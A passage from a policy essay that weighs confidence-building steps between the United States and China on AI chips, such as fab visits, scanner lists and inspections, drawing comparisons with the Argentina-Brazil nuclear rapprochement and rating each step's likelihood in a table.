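The leaders' personal commitment is the condition most favourable to reciprocal visits. Four meetings between Trump and Xi in a year would be more than Alfonsín and Sarney managed, and Trump has held back some chip controls to protect the relationship. "As long as you and I are in charge," he told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem." But that assurance depends on both men staying in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Menem and Collor continued the nuclear talks after succeeding Alfonsín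 and Sarney, but neither faced a legislature in which both parties distrusted the other country. Trump's friendliness has also not extended to technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up," he said around the time of the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Unlike Sarney, Xi does not need a visit to assert himself over the armed forces, and he could probably order SMIC to admit visitors. But its managers would still want protection from China's 2023 counter-espionage law, which covers any documents or data that bear on national security.

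Trump has less freedom to arrange such visits. Companies own the fabs, export law covers what visitors may see, and Congress can cut off funding. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending on direct cooperation with the Chinese government without special clearance, and it could restrict fab visits the same way with one paragraph in a budget bill. The political mood would favour such a restriction. On 3 December senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how banned chips had reached China, in a scandal that also involves an alleged Chinese spy (City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026)). Huang said he did not believe that his company had knowingly sold chips that were diverted. Accusations of spying helped to end exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in 1999.

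### The people who would have to be persuaded

Some Americans want limits on AI that both countries could check. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A pause would be hard to defend if it bound only American companies while Chinese ones carried on, so its supporters need some way to see what China is doing. The number of AI chips is one of the few things an outsider might be able to count. Supporters have less reason to want a fab tour, because it would verify nothing and a government that wanted to delay real limits could point to it as progress.

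Trump and Bessent reject the premise. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. If he is right, slowing down would leave the United States more exposed, and there would be no limit for inspectors to verify. But even a government that intends to stay ahead benefits from knowing how fast its rival is advancing. A visit could partly test Bessent's estimate that China is many years behind.

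Beijing sees the controls as an unfair attempt to hold back its economy, and the country that imposes them is asking it for openness. Chinese officials could reasonably answer any request to see SMIC by asking the United States to lift the controls first. American officials would reply that the controls exist because nobody can tell what China's chips are for. Each side therefore wants the other to move first. Alfonsín moved first at Pilcaniyeu, but he was not giving up a lead that he thought protected his country.

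Sceptics of any access argue that each country would give away more than it learned from visits. Analysts can already take Chinese chips apart, study satellite pictures of fabs and read ASML's sales figures. A guided tour would add a count of scanners at one site, and in exchange engineers from a rival industry would get to look around. The sceptics are right about the information, but their argument is less convincing about the politics, because visitors also learned fairly little from touring the Argentine and Brazilian enrichment plants, and those tours still made the next request easier to grant.

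### Judging each step

The table rates the steps for the next two or three years. "Already present" means the two governments have agreed to the step for AI, even if they have not yet carried it out.

| Step | Judgement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI | Already present | Collapse of the trade truce, or a November round that never met |
| Notice of AI accidents | Already present on paper | A first alert would strengthen it; a hidden accident would discredit it |
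| Joint declaration about fabs | Conceivable | Chips would have to join the agenda of the AI talks |
| Advance notice of chipmaking breakthroughs | Conceivable | A Chinese decision to announce a working EUV scanner |
| Engineers working together outside commercial fabs | Conceivable | Legal cover in both countries; another spying case would end it |
| Visit to a fab that makes older chips | Conceivable | An invitation from either leader |
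| Visit to an advanced fab | Remote | A deal on export controls, or a promise not to use the visit to enforce them |
| Exchanged lists of scanners | Remote | Dutch and Japanese support, and an American reason to trade rather than block |
| Shared register | Remote | An agreed limit on AI or chips that needed checking |
| Inspection by right | Remote | The same, plus laws in both countries |

Advance notice is more likely than it may seem, because Chinese companies have begun to advertise their progress. In September 2025 Huawei published its plans for AI chips up to 2028. If Beijing already intended to announce a working EUV scanner, it would lose nothing by calling Washington the evening before, and Sarney did no more than that in 1987.

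Cooperation between engineers could grow out of the AI talks. If the two governments compare methods of testing models, specialists will have to meet, and they could later use the same meetings to discuss seals or counters for chipmaking machines. The subject would need to seem uncontroversial, since an exchange about tamper-proof seals in a university clean room is easier to defend at a Senate hearing than one about chip yields.

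The only plausible first visit is to a fab that makes older chips for cars or household appliances. Such fabs have few secrets, and China already has most of the equipment they need. Both countries also have a stake in the trade in these chips. A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, interrupted supplies of simple chips to carmakers in 2025. A tour would reveal almost nothing about AI, but officials would have to settle who may visit, what visitors may photograph, which companies must consent and how to protect what visitors learn. Officials could use the same rules later at a more sensitive plant.

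Visits to an advanced fab would be harder to arrange, and more summits alone would probably not be enough. Washington would have to want information about Chinese output more than it wanted to restrict that output, and Beijing would have to believe that it did. The most likely causes of such a change are a Chinese EUV scanner in volume production, which would make the restrictions less useful, or an AI accident serious enough to make both governments want limits. Both are possible before 2030. The first things to watch are whether the truce lasts past 10 January 2027 and whether anyone confirms that the delegations met in November.
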